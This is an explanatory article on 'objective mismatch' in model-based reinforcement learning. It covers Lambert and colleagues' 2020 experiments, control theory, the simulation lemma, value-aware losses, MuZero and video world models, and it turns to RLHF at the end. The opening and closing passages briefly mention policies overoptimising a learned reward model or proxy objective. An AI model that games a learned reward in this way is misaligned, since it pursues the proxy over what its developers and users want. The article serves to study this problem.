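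In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected people's choices between summaries, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used it instead of ROUGE as the reward for reinforcement learning. The training signal was now based on readers' opinions of the summaries rather than overlap with a reference text. Because the reward model was only a learned approximation of those opinions, there was a risk of overoptimisation.

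## A learned model of the world and the controller that uses it: the problem named in 2020

Unlike a translation model, whose output people judge directly, a dynamics model affects the result only through the controller that plans with it. In 2020 Lambert and colleagues tested whether better predictions lead to better control.

### Two optimisations in one loop

The agent first acts, often at random, and fits a dynamics model to the transitions it records. A controller then plans new actions with the model, and the agent adds the results to its data and starts again. Lambert and colleagues treat the fitting and the planning as separate optimisations:

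$$\text{Training:}\quad \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)$$

$$\text{Control:}\quad \arg\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+T}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T} r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right]$$

Training fits the parameters $\theta$ to the $N$ recorded transitions. The controller keeps $\theta$ fixed and plans up to $T$ steps ahead from the current state $s_t$. The subscript $p_\theta$ means that the later states are the model's predictions. The reward $r$ appears only in the control step, so training gives no extra weight to states where a wrong prediction would greatly reduce the reward.

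The experiments used PETS, an algorithm that Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018. Its dynamics model is a neural network, or an ensemble of five, that predicts a probability distribution over the next state. In the simpler of the two test tasks, the controller plans by drawing 400 candidate sequences of 25 actions and scoring them with the model. It keeps the best 40, draws new candidates that resemble them and repeats this for five rounds. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new state.

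### Data from everywhere or data from the path

Lambert and colleagues trace the mismatch to system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models of machines from measurements. In the version they describe, engineers first drive the machine through a planned range of states and actions, then fit a model, and only then apply it to a task. They assume that the measurements cover all states and actions, that data are practically unlimited, and that the model is therefore accurate everywhere. Such a model would work for any task, so engineers would have no reason to consider the reward while fitting it.

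A learning agent violates these assumptions. Model-based reinforcement learning is meant to work with few trials, so the agent collects data while pursuing its goal, and most of the data lie near its path to that goal. Lambert and colleagues show the effect on cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. They trained models with the goal at the centre of the track, then moved the goal without retraining. Performance dropped as the goal moved further away, because most of the data came from positions near the centre.

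Collecting data from everywhere can also slow learning. When the team added up to 20,000 random transitions to the cartpole training set, the agents with the most irrelevant data learned somewhat more slowly. A network of limited size has to fit all the data it receives, including data irrelevant to the task.

### What control engineers already knew

By 1990 control engineers were working on the same problem. The control theorist Michel Gevers writes in *Modelling, Identification and Control* that engineers had previously estimated the best possible model and then designed the controller. A new line of research, "identification for control", instead tried to fit models to the controller's needs. Gevers explains the reason for this change with two principles that he credits to a 1989 paper by R. E. Skelton.

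One principle is that a tiny modelling error can ruin control. Gevers compares two systems, which engineers would describe by these transfer functions:

$$G_1(s) = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad G_2(s) = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}$$

$G_1$ responds gradually to a sudden input, with a time constant of one second. $G_2$ adds a lag of a tenth of a second, so the two responses look much alike without feedback or with a weak feedback controller that multiplies the measured error by 1. If the controller multiplies the error by 100 instead, $G_1$ settles smoothly within a few hundredths of a second, while $G_2$ overshoots its final value by about 58 per cent and oscillates.

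The other principle is that a very poor model can be good enough. The model $1/s$ predicts that a constant input will make the output rise forever, whereas the output of $G_1$ levels off. Under the strong controller the two behave almost identically, because feedback corrects the output long before the difference builds up. Gevers concludes that engineers can judge a model only together with the controller that will use it. Lecture slides from Linköping University say that a model may be bad as long as it is reliable in certain frequency ranges.

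A full model of the mechanism that keeps a compact disc player's laser on its track would need about 150 state variables. According to Gevers, a team that fitted a model specifically for control needed only 16, and the resulting controller performed very well.

Fitting a model to the controller's needs was difficult because engineers calculate the controller from the model. For one simple control objective, Gevers shows that the gap between the designed and the actual output equals a filtered version of the model's prediction error. Engineers know how to minimise prediction error, but here changing the model's parameters also changes the controller and hence the data, and standard methods cannot handle all these effects at once. Engineers therefore alternated between refitting the model to data collected with the current controller and redesigning the controller. Gevers and two colleagues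 showed in 1995 that this alternation does not in general reach the best available controller, though process engineers adopted it anyway.

The loop of model-based reinforcement learning alternates in much the same way. Lambert and colleagues cite one paper from this research, *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (1996). In it, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne showed that if the chosen type of model can represent the true system exactly, engineers get the best controller by collecting data with feedback switched on. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues added measurements on large numbers of neural network models and named the problem "objective mismatch".

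### Was the phrase new?

Lambert and Calandra trace the phrase "objective mismatch" to model-based reinforcement learning and cite the 2020 paper. They seem to be right about the exact phrase, although the words are common enough that someone may have combined them earlier.

Similar terms were in print. "Loss-evaluation mismatch" dates from 2016, and *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) describes a method that adjusts the loss during training to suit the evaluation metric. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues came closest to the later definition in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2018). They observed that researchers usually minimise a surrogate such as negative log-likelihood "with the hope" that useful representations will follow, and called such methods "typically mismatched to the target task". Also in 2020, Stuhr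 and Brauer used "objective function mismatch" for the same problem in representation learning.

### Likelihood against reward in 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a harder task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They measured each model's accuracy by the log-likelihood it gave to three kinds of data, and its usefulness by the average reward its controller earned over ten trials.

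The expert data came from controllers that performed very well. The on-policy data came from PETS at the end of a trial in which it solved the task. The third kind of data covered the whole space of states and actions. For cartpole, this was an even grid of 16,807 points, with seven values for each of the five state and action variables. Half-cheetah has too many variables for a grid, so the team drew 200,000 points at random. The table gives the correlation between log-likelihood and reward, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

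| Task | Expert data | On-policy data | Whole space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.59 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues say that likelihood and reward rise together on expert data, and that this trend breaks down as the data cover more of the space. The cartpole figures fit that description, but the half-cheetah figures don't, because the correlation there is lowest on expert data. The models form two separate groups on these data, which the team links to early trials in which the robot got into a position it could not recover from.

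Even at the highest correlation coefficient, 0.59, a linear relation with likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. Over the whole space, cartpole likelihood is almost no help in predicting which controller is better.

Lambert and colleagues say that the correlation would be perfect if the usual assumptions held, but that standard is too strict, at least for cartpole. Reward in that task cannot go much above 180, and in a separate run the controller reached that level well before the model's loss reached its minimum. Once the controller has solved the task, further gains in the model's accuracy cannot raise the reward, so they lower the correlation without doing any harm. Averaging only ten trials also leaves some noise in the rewards, which weakens any correlation.

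The way the team measured accuracy also explains part of the gap. Its standard procedure calculated likelihood on small batches of unrelated transitions, where one outlier can dominate, but the controller chooses between whole sequences of actions. When the team calculated likelihood on unbroken stretches of a run instead, the on-policy correlation for half-cheetah rose to 0.63, from either 0.46 or 0.49 (the paper prints both figures). Larger batches of unrelated transitions gave 0.54, so batch size accounts for only part of the improvement. For cartpole the change was negligible, from 0.34 to 0.36.

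*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey, summarizes the research as showing that predictive accuracy is often not correlated with the quality of actions. The 2020 figures alone support the weaker claim that accuracy and reward are positively but loosely related on the states the controller visits, so likelihood is a poor way to choose between models.

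### Reward peaks before the loss does

In a second experiment, the team trained 50 cartpole models of each type on the grid data and ran the controller after every epoch, or pass through the data. With networks that predict a probability distribution, reward rose to a high level and later fell, while the loss on held-out grid data was still slowly improving at 500 epochs. Using that loss to decide when to stop would have given a worse controller than one available much earlier. Networks that predict a single next state never reached full performance.

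Lambert and colleagues write in the caption that these models "eventually over-fit", even though the held-out loss shows no overfitting. The models were still improving on average over the whole space, but they were getting worse in the region that a successful controller uses. Their error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so monitoring likelihood on those states could have given a useful warning in this experiment. Lambert and colleagues call the result encouraging because it suggests that the mismatch may be preventable in simple tasks.

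Training only on on-policy data produced the reverse problem, in which error on the grid rose rapidly. This matters little while the controller stays near its usual path, but it makes the model unsafe to use for a different goal.

### A worse controller with the same likelihood

Measuring likelihood on-policy does not fully remove the problem. Lambert and colleagues started with a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and whose on-policy log-likelihood was 4.827. The log-likelihood can be positive because the states are continuous, so the model assigns probability densities, which can exceed 1. The researchers then searched for a version of the model that would control badly, using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. The search changed only the last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters, and heavily penalised any drop in likelihood.

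The average reward over five trials fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The plans made with the two models looked similar except for a peak at step 25, where a small change in the predictions led the controller to choose a different action.

The experiment proves that a model can have high likelihood on the relevant states and still lead to poor control. It does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, since the team started from a single network and searched for one on purpose. Planning carries a milder version of the same risk. *Mismatched No More*, a later paper, warns that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model makes mistakes. The PETS controller compares about 2,000 candidate action sequences at each step and favours those with the highest predicted reward, so a sequence that looks good only because of a prediction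 error has a better than random chance of being chosen.

The team also compared ordinary models that had similar likelihoods but very different rewards, and found no clear reason for the difference in the plans the models produced.

### Weighting the data by distance from the best path

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues made errors near the best path count for more. They multiplied the loss on each transition $y$ by a weight

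$$\omega(y) = c\,e^{-d^*(y)}$$

where $d^*(y)$ is the distance from the transition to the nearest of 200 points on an expert's run and $c$ is a constant. The weight falls by 63 per cent with each additional unit of distance.

To test it, they sampled 25 million cartpole transitions evenly across the space and built training sets of 10 to 2,500 points, some confined to the area near the expert's path and others spread widely. With small training sets, weighting raised the average reward. With larger ones, results varied more from trial to trial. Models trained only on points very close to the path performed worse. The controller involves some randomness and strays from the path, so the model also needs to be accurate for nearby states.

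The method's obvious drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that it requires the best path in advance. An agent that already had this path would have little left to learn. Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid that requirement, but the team argues against it because the model would then concentrate on states near the goal and neglect the states the agent must pass through to get there. Other researchers had already proposed losses based on the value of the predicted states.

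Lambert and colleagues describe their experiments as an initial exploration. They tracked reward during training only on cartpole, because the other task's large datasets required too much computation, and they say their comparisons of plans need quantitative measures. They tested one algorithm, PETS, and recommend repeating the work on others. Their analysis also leaves out how the dataset changes as the agent learns, a central feature of the loop they set out to describe. Both tasks were simulations, so the study gives no direct evidence about physical machines.

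### A two-action example

A more accurate model can lead to a worse choice. In an example with a single decision, action a succeeds with probability 0.52 and action b with probability 0.48. An agent tries both equally often, fits a model to the outcomes and then always takes the action with the higher predicted chance of success.

| Model | Prediction for a | Prediction for b | Expected log-likelihood per action | Choice | Actual success rate |
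|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.692 | a | 0.52 |
| Model 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.694 | b | 0.48 |
| Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.160 | a | 0.52 |
| Model 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.694 | a | 0.52 |

For model 1, the log-likelihood of action a is $0.52 \ln 0.49 + 0.48 \ln 0.51 = -0.694$, and that of action b is the same. Model 1 is almost as good as the exact model by this measure, yet it ranks the worse action higher. Model 2 is very wrong about both actions but ranks them correctly. Model 3 has the same likelihood as model 1 to three decimal places, but it also ranks the actions correctly. Its errors are as large as model 1's but in the opposite direction, which barely affects the likelihood.

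More data would eventually correct model 1. The agent would need to try each action about 1,250 times before the gap of 0.04 between the actions' success rates was twice its standard error. A model that can represent only some patterns might stay wrong however much data it had.

The mistake also has a small effect. With Model 1, the agent succeeds four fewer times in every hundred tries. The loss could not have been much larger, because a model that is off by 0.03 on each action can reverse the order of two actions only if their true success rates differ by at most 0.06.

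### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The simulation lemma extends this reasoning to long sequences of decisions. It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V$ be the expected total discounted reward of a policy in the real environment and $\hat V$ the total that the model predicts for the same policy. Suppose that in every state the model's reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ when we add up the differences. Then

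$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At a single step, the model's predicted reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and the model puts up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. A state's value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total from earning the maximum reward forever, so the misplaced probability changes the estimated value by at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. Both errors can recur at every later step, and adding them up with discounting multiplies their sum by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

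The bound, $B$, applies to the error in predicting one policy's reward. An agent picks the policy that looks best in the model, and Lobel and Parr show that it can lose at most $2B$ by doing so. The model can underestimate the reward of the truly best policy by at most $B$ and overestimate that of the picked policy by at most $B$. Since the picked policy looks at least as good in the model, its true reward is at most $2B$ below that of the best policy.

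If the model is exact, both errors are zero and so is the possible loss, so there is no mismatch, provided that the controller can find the best policy in the model. Consistent surrogate losses have a similar property, since perfect success on the substitute also brings success on the target. Likelihood training also lowers a limit on the model's error. By Pinsker's inequality, the total difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones is at most the square root of twice the gap between the model's expected log-likelihood and the best achievable value. For model 1 the gap is 0.0018, so the limit is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0018} = 0.06$, which equals the model's actual difference.

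The guarantee is often weak for inexact models. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total reward is 100. If a model has the right rewards but misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step ($\epsilon_T = 0.02$), the lemma's bound on the prediction error is 99, which excludes almost no possible error. The bound is so loose because, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

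Lobel and Parr found that the original bound is needlessly loose in such cases. Its proof lets fresh probability go astray at every step without limit, until more than all of it is in the wrong place. In fact, after $t$ steps the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. Using this, they prove

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

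which gives about 50 instead of 99 in the example. No smaller bound is possible from the same information, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case the environment has two states, one paying 1 at each step and the other paying 0, and the agent stays for ever in whichever state it starts in. The model wrongly predicts a 1 per cent chance per step of slipping from the good state to the bad one, which halves the predicted total.

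This worst case for prediction does not harm control, because no action in that environment makes any difference. The lemma limits the loss that a model's errors can cause, but the actual loss may be anywhere from zero to that limit, so the lemma cannot rank two inexact models by usefulness. In the two-action example, it guarantees that model 1 loses no more than 0.06 and model 2 no more than 0.76, while model 1 actually loses 0.04 and model 2 loses nothing.

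The lemma also assumes a limit on the error in every state, whereas likelihood training reduces the average error over the recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version for errors averaged over the data that a particular policy collected. This average can be small even if the errors are large in states that are rare in the data, so it guarantees little once the controller starts to visit those states.

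An exact form of the lemma shows which errors matter. Lecture slides by Jamieson at the University of Washington express the difference between the true value $Q^\pi$ of each action and its predicted value $\hat Q^\pi$ as

$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat P)\,V^\pi$$

where $P$ and $\hat P$ hold the true and predicted transition probabilities. The model's error, $P - \hat P$, enters only after multiplication by $V^\pi$, the value of the states that follow. If the model confuses two states of equal value, the error vanishes from the product. If it confuses a safe state with a disastrous one, even a small error can change the decision. Likelihood takes no account of these values.

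*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that bounds of this kind are already tight, so improvement has to come from changing the model's training objective.

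## Training world models for the decisions they serve, 2017 to 2026

Some researchers had begun to change the model's training objective before Lambert and colleagues named the problem in 2020. *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) called likelihood training "an overkill" because it ignores how the agent will use the model. The paper's alternative, value-aware model learning (VAML), penalises only errors that change the predicted value of an action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it.

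### Errors that change a value

Many agents estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states that may follow. This calculation is a Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The model $\hat P$ affects the result only through the average in the last term. For one state and action, with $P$ as the true probabilities, the two losses are

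$$\text{Likelihood:}\quad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat P(s' \mid s,a)}$$

$$\text{VAML:}\quad \left|\sum_{s'} \left[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\right]V(s')\right|^2$$

The likelihood loss is written here as a KL divergence, which is smallest when the likelihood is highest. Suppose a robot's next move could take it into either of two equally good corridors or down a flight of stairs.

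| Next state | Value | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Right corridor | 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average value | | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| KL divergence | | | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| VAML loss | | | 0 | 1 |

Likelihood training selects B, even though A gives the move exactly the right value. A confuses the two corridors, which makes no difference to the robot, while B predicts twice the true risk of the stairs.

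Pinsker's inequality still guarantees that a model with a very good likelihood gives accurate values, but the bound is loose. For model A, it limits the error in the average value to about 10, while the actual error is zero. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) gives an extreme example in which every state has the same value, so every model has a VAML loss of zero, however inaccurate it is.

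The agent doesn't know the true values while it is still learning. The 2017 method therefore minimises the loss for the worst value function in a chosen set, which is a hard optimisation problem in general. Farahmand's later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current estimate $\hat V_k$ instead. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with the immediate rewards and applies the Bellman update repeatedly. Each round needs the model to average only one function correctly, so the agent can refit the model in each round by minimising

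$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat V_k(s_i') - \sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s_i,a_i)\,\hat V_k(s')\right|^2$$

over its $n$ recorded transitions.

The choice of value functions determines how far VAML departs from ordinary prediction. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) showed in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case loss over all functions below a certain steepness is equivalent to the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and its definition does not depend on any particular task.

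### Value equivalence and MuZero

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) turned this idea into a definition. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. When the sets are small, many models are equivalent to the real environment, including some that are much simpler. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true model remains.

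A perfect model is optimal for both likelihood and value equivalence, so the two objectives conflict only when the agent can't obtain one. If the network is too small or there is too little data, the model will be wrong somewhere, and the objective determines where. Grimm and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should use its limited capacity for what planning needs.

They also argue that the principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, which DeepMind had introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero converts an observation, such as a picture of a Go board, into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. Its model then predicts how this hidden state changes with each action. Training doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the board. It requires accurate predictions of rewards,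 values and good moves. In simplified form, the value part of the loss after $m$ predicted steps is

$$\left(\hat V(\hat s_{t+m}) - \left[r_{t+m} + \gamma V(s_{t+m+1})\right]\right)^2$$

where $\hat s_{t+m}$ is the model's predicted state and the bracket holds a value estimated from what really happened. MuZero set a new state of the art on Atari games and played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. This proves that an agent can plan extremely well with a model that was never trained to predict observations. It doesn't isolate the contribution of the loss, because MuZero also inherited the powerful search of its predecessor, AlphaZero.

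### Other families of remedy

In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ran Wei, Nathan Lambert and three colleagues sorted 46 papers on the problem into four families: value equivalence (the most common), distribution correction, differentiable planning and control as inference.

Distribution correction keeps the likelihood loss but gives more weight to relevant data:

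$$\max_{\hat P}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i,a_i)\,\log \hat P(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i)$$

In one method, AMPL, the weight $w$ is how often the current policy reaches a state and action divided by how often the data-collecting policy did. A state and action that the current policy reaches four times as often counts four times as much. Unlike the weighting that Lambert and colleagues tried in 2020, this doesn't require knowing the best path in advance. AMPL outperformed several leading methods on most tasks in a standard benchmark for learning from a fixed dataset, and the survey describes the weights as crucial to that result.

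Differentiable planning treats the planner as part of the network, so training can calculate how a change in the model would change the agent's decisions. In Optimal Model Design, for example, an inner optimization finds the action values that fit the learned model, and an outer one adjusts the model until those values also satisfy the Bellman equation on real data. Another method in this family matched the performance of Dreamer, a popular agent that learns from video, on two simulated robots with about a tenth of the data.

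Many of the gains over likelihood appeared when researchers restricted the model or gave it irrelevant information to predict. Grimm and colleagues' loss beat likelihood on two small tasks and cartpole when they limited the complexity of the model's transition table. Optimal Model Design beat likelihood on cartpole and one simulated robot when the network was small or the state included distracting variables. A variant of VAML that predicts policy gradients did worse than likelihood on a simple linear control problem, but much better once the researchers added irrelevant variables. On simulated robots, it performed about as well as likelihood with or without irrelevant variables. This pattern matches the theory and implies that a large network with ample data may gain little from a value-aware loss.

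### One objective for model and policy

Control as inference puts the model and the policy under a single objective. The method in *Mismatched No More*, published by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues in 2021, treats a run's total reward as the probability that the run solves the task. For positive rewards, they prove that

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left((1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log\frac{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)} + c\right)\right]$$

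where $c = -(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$ is a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the reward that the policy really earns. The right side is an average over runs simulated in the model, and it is a lower bound for any model and any policy. Training adjusts both to raise the right side. The term with the two probabilities penalises simulated transitions that are less likely in reality than in the model.

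Surprisingly, the model that maximises this bound is too optimistic. Suppose that a single action leads to a total reward of 3 or 1 with equal probability. The expected reward is 2, whose logarithm is 0.69. An accurate model gives a bound of $0.5\ln 3 + 0.5\ln 1 = 0.55$. A model that gives the better outcome a probability of 0.75 does better:

$$0.75\left(\ln 3 + \ln\frac{0.5}{0.75}\right) + 0.25\left(\ln 1 + \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25}\right) = 0.69$$

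This model predicts a reward of 2.5, which is too high. The penalty corrects for the overestimate, and in this example the bound equals the true value.

The true probabilities $P$ are unknown, so the agent estimates the penalty with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. The bound holds only if the classifier is optimal.

In a ten-by-ten grid where random drift pushed the agent about, the method solved the task faster than ordinary Q-learning with a perfect model. Its own model had skewed the predicted drift towards the goal. In another grid, the model had to make the same prediction for every square in a block of nine, which made it wrong near walls. The agent still reached the goal because the penalty kept it away from those areas. Without the penalty, it tried to go through a wall.

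But the penalty also discouraged exploration and hurt performance on larger robotic tasks. So on those tasks the researchers trained the policy on the ordinary reward and kept the new objective only for the model. Their benchmark results are for this simplified method, in which the model and the policy no longer share an objective.

On three simulated locomotion tasks, the method performed about as well as MBPO, a leading alternative with a likelihood-trained model. It beat MBPO on all four tasks in which a robotic hand manipulated objects, but beat a model-free method on only two. The researchers think it probably succeeded on these tasks because its model was more accurate. If so, better prediction explains the gain, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether aligning the objectives helped.

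### The case for keeping prediction

A loss based on the agent's own value estimates depends on their quality, and early in training they are poor. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Claas Voelcker and colleagues, addresses a resulting instability. VAML may push the model towards a state far from any in the data, where the value estimate is meaningless but happens to match the target. The paper's remedy compares predicted and real states directly, and gives each state variable a weight that grows with its effect on the value:

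$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}\right)^2\left(\hat s_j - s_j'\right)^2$$

where $\hat s$ is the predicted next state and $s'$ the real one. This is a prediction loss again, with more weight on the variables that matter. According to the 2023 survey, it was robust to bad early value estimates. With large networks it ended up about level with likelihood training, and it did better with small networks or distracting variables.

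Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues later disputed the charge of instability in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025). They found IterVAML stable when they used it with a modern network that plans in a hidden state, as MuZero does. But to get beyond trivial performance on simulated humanoids, they had to add a second loss that trained the model to predict the next hidden state.

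The same paper proves that, when models are stochastic, the IterVAML and MuZero losses as normally computed can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. They use samples from the model, which adds the variance of the predicted values to the loss. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the model can also predict a state worth 4. The perfect model has the correct average value, 5, but its variance adds 25 to the loss. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 adds only 1, the squared difference from the correct average, so minimising the loss selects the wrong model.

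Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples, estimating the variance and subtracting it. On 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was almost deterministic. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs. It fixes the training of the model but not of the value function, for which Voelcker and colleagues recommend a separate, standard loss.

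MuZero itself largely avoids the problem because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, there is a deterministic model that gives the right average value even in a random environment. In the example, that model would predict a state worth exactly 5.

Another objection is that a model trained for one task may be useless for another, whereas an accurate model serves any task. *Mismatched No More* tested this, but only in one small grid, so its evidence is limited. Its optimistic model didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks and sometimes sped it up on similar ones. TD-MPC, an agent described in the 2023 survey, provides stronger evidence against the objection. Its developers trained it on 80 tasks together, and after fine-tuning it performed almost twice as well on new tasks as an agent trained from scratch.

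The Dreamer agents are the main practical argument for prediction. They train their model to reconstruct each image's pixels, including details irrelevant to the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this violates the value-aware principle, but that whether this matters depends on the task. Dreamer-v3 was among the state-of-the-art agents until TD-MPC substantially outperformed it on 104 control tasks. TD-MPC doesn't reconstruct images, but it still learns to predict values, rewards and its own next hidden state. The two agents also choose actions differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training loss.

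### Video models that look right

Researchers also use large video generators as world models for robots. Given a camera image and a planned action, the generator produces a video of what would happen next. Developers often judge these models by how realistic the videos look. One common measure is the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) questions the assumption that a better score means a better simulator.

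*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much video models help an agent act. A vision-language model proposed several plans, the video model simulated each one, and the agent carried out the most promising before planning again. The table shows success rates for recognising hidden objects (551 trials), finding the place shown in a photograph (144) and moving objects with a robot arm (200), all in simulation. Post-training means further training on actions and observations from the same kind of simulator.

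| World model | Recognition (%) | Navigation (%) | Manipulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| SVD, as released | 57.7 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| SVD, post-trained | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| Wan2.1, post-trained | 62.6 | 45.1 | not given |
| Runway Gen4, as released | 64.8 | not given | not given |

Simulated futures helped with recognition and navigation. But in manipulation, the best gain over the same agent without a world model was two percentage points, or four trials in 200, which could easily be chance. A weaker starting policy improved more, from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent.

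Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual quality alone doesn't guarantee success and that controllability matters more. They measured visual quality with two networks trained to match people's preferences for images, and controllability by how similar the predicted images were to those the agent saw after acting. This measure of controllability is a form of predictive accuracy. The study therefore shows that attractive videos are a poor guide to success, and it supports the view that accurate prediction of an action's consequences is a useful one. Runway Gen4 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since it had the best recognition score even though it was controlled only by text prompts and had no post-training.

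Recognition with SVD rose steadily from 56.8 to 61.0 per cent as the number of post-training examples increased from 400 to 80,000. The post-trained SVD, with 1.5 billion parameters, also beat the released version of Wan2.2, a newer and much larger generator, which reached 59.5 per cent. The extra data contained no rewards, so the improvement came from further training in prediction in the relevant setting, much as in distribution correction.

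Two related benchmarks also found that high visual quality did not ensure usefulness. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited improvement on robotics-specific measures. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) scored videos on 16 metrics in two simulators and on a real two-armed robot, and found that the same two generators did badly on physical dynamics.

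A world model can also evaluate a robot's policy without running the robot. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that for this use the model must preserve whatever determines which policy is better, and that small errors can accumulate as the policy keeps acting on generated images. *ProWorld* (2026) compared success rates inside three world models with real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task.

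| World model | Correlation with real success rates | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.94 |

These results come from ProWorld's own developers, and the correlations are uncertain because they rest on only 12 data points. The 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.67 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.90. The developers also trained a version without recordings of failed attempts. Its correlation was almost as high, at 0.93, but it overestimated how often bad policies succeed. The fitted line implies that a policy that always failed in reality would succeed 18 per cent of the time in that version and 11 per cent of the time in the full model. A model's results can therefore correlate strongly with real ones while its absolute success rates are misleading, which matters to a developer deciding whether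 a policy is good enough to use.

Success in a conventional simulator is also an imperfect guide to success on a real robot. *WorldArena 2.0* used world models to generate training data and plan actions for robots, and its tasks included two physical ones, pouring water and wiping a table. Success rates on the real robot were low and only weakly associated with success in one of the simulators.

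## The term carried over to RLHF, 2023 to 2024

In most work on world models, the task's designer supplies the reward, but in RLHF the reward is learned. By 2023 researchers were asking how far they could trust the learned reward. In his 2023 conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the OpenAI researcher John Schulman described RLHF as "a chain of approximations" and warned that any one of them can take the result further from what developers wanted.

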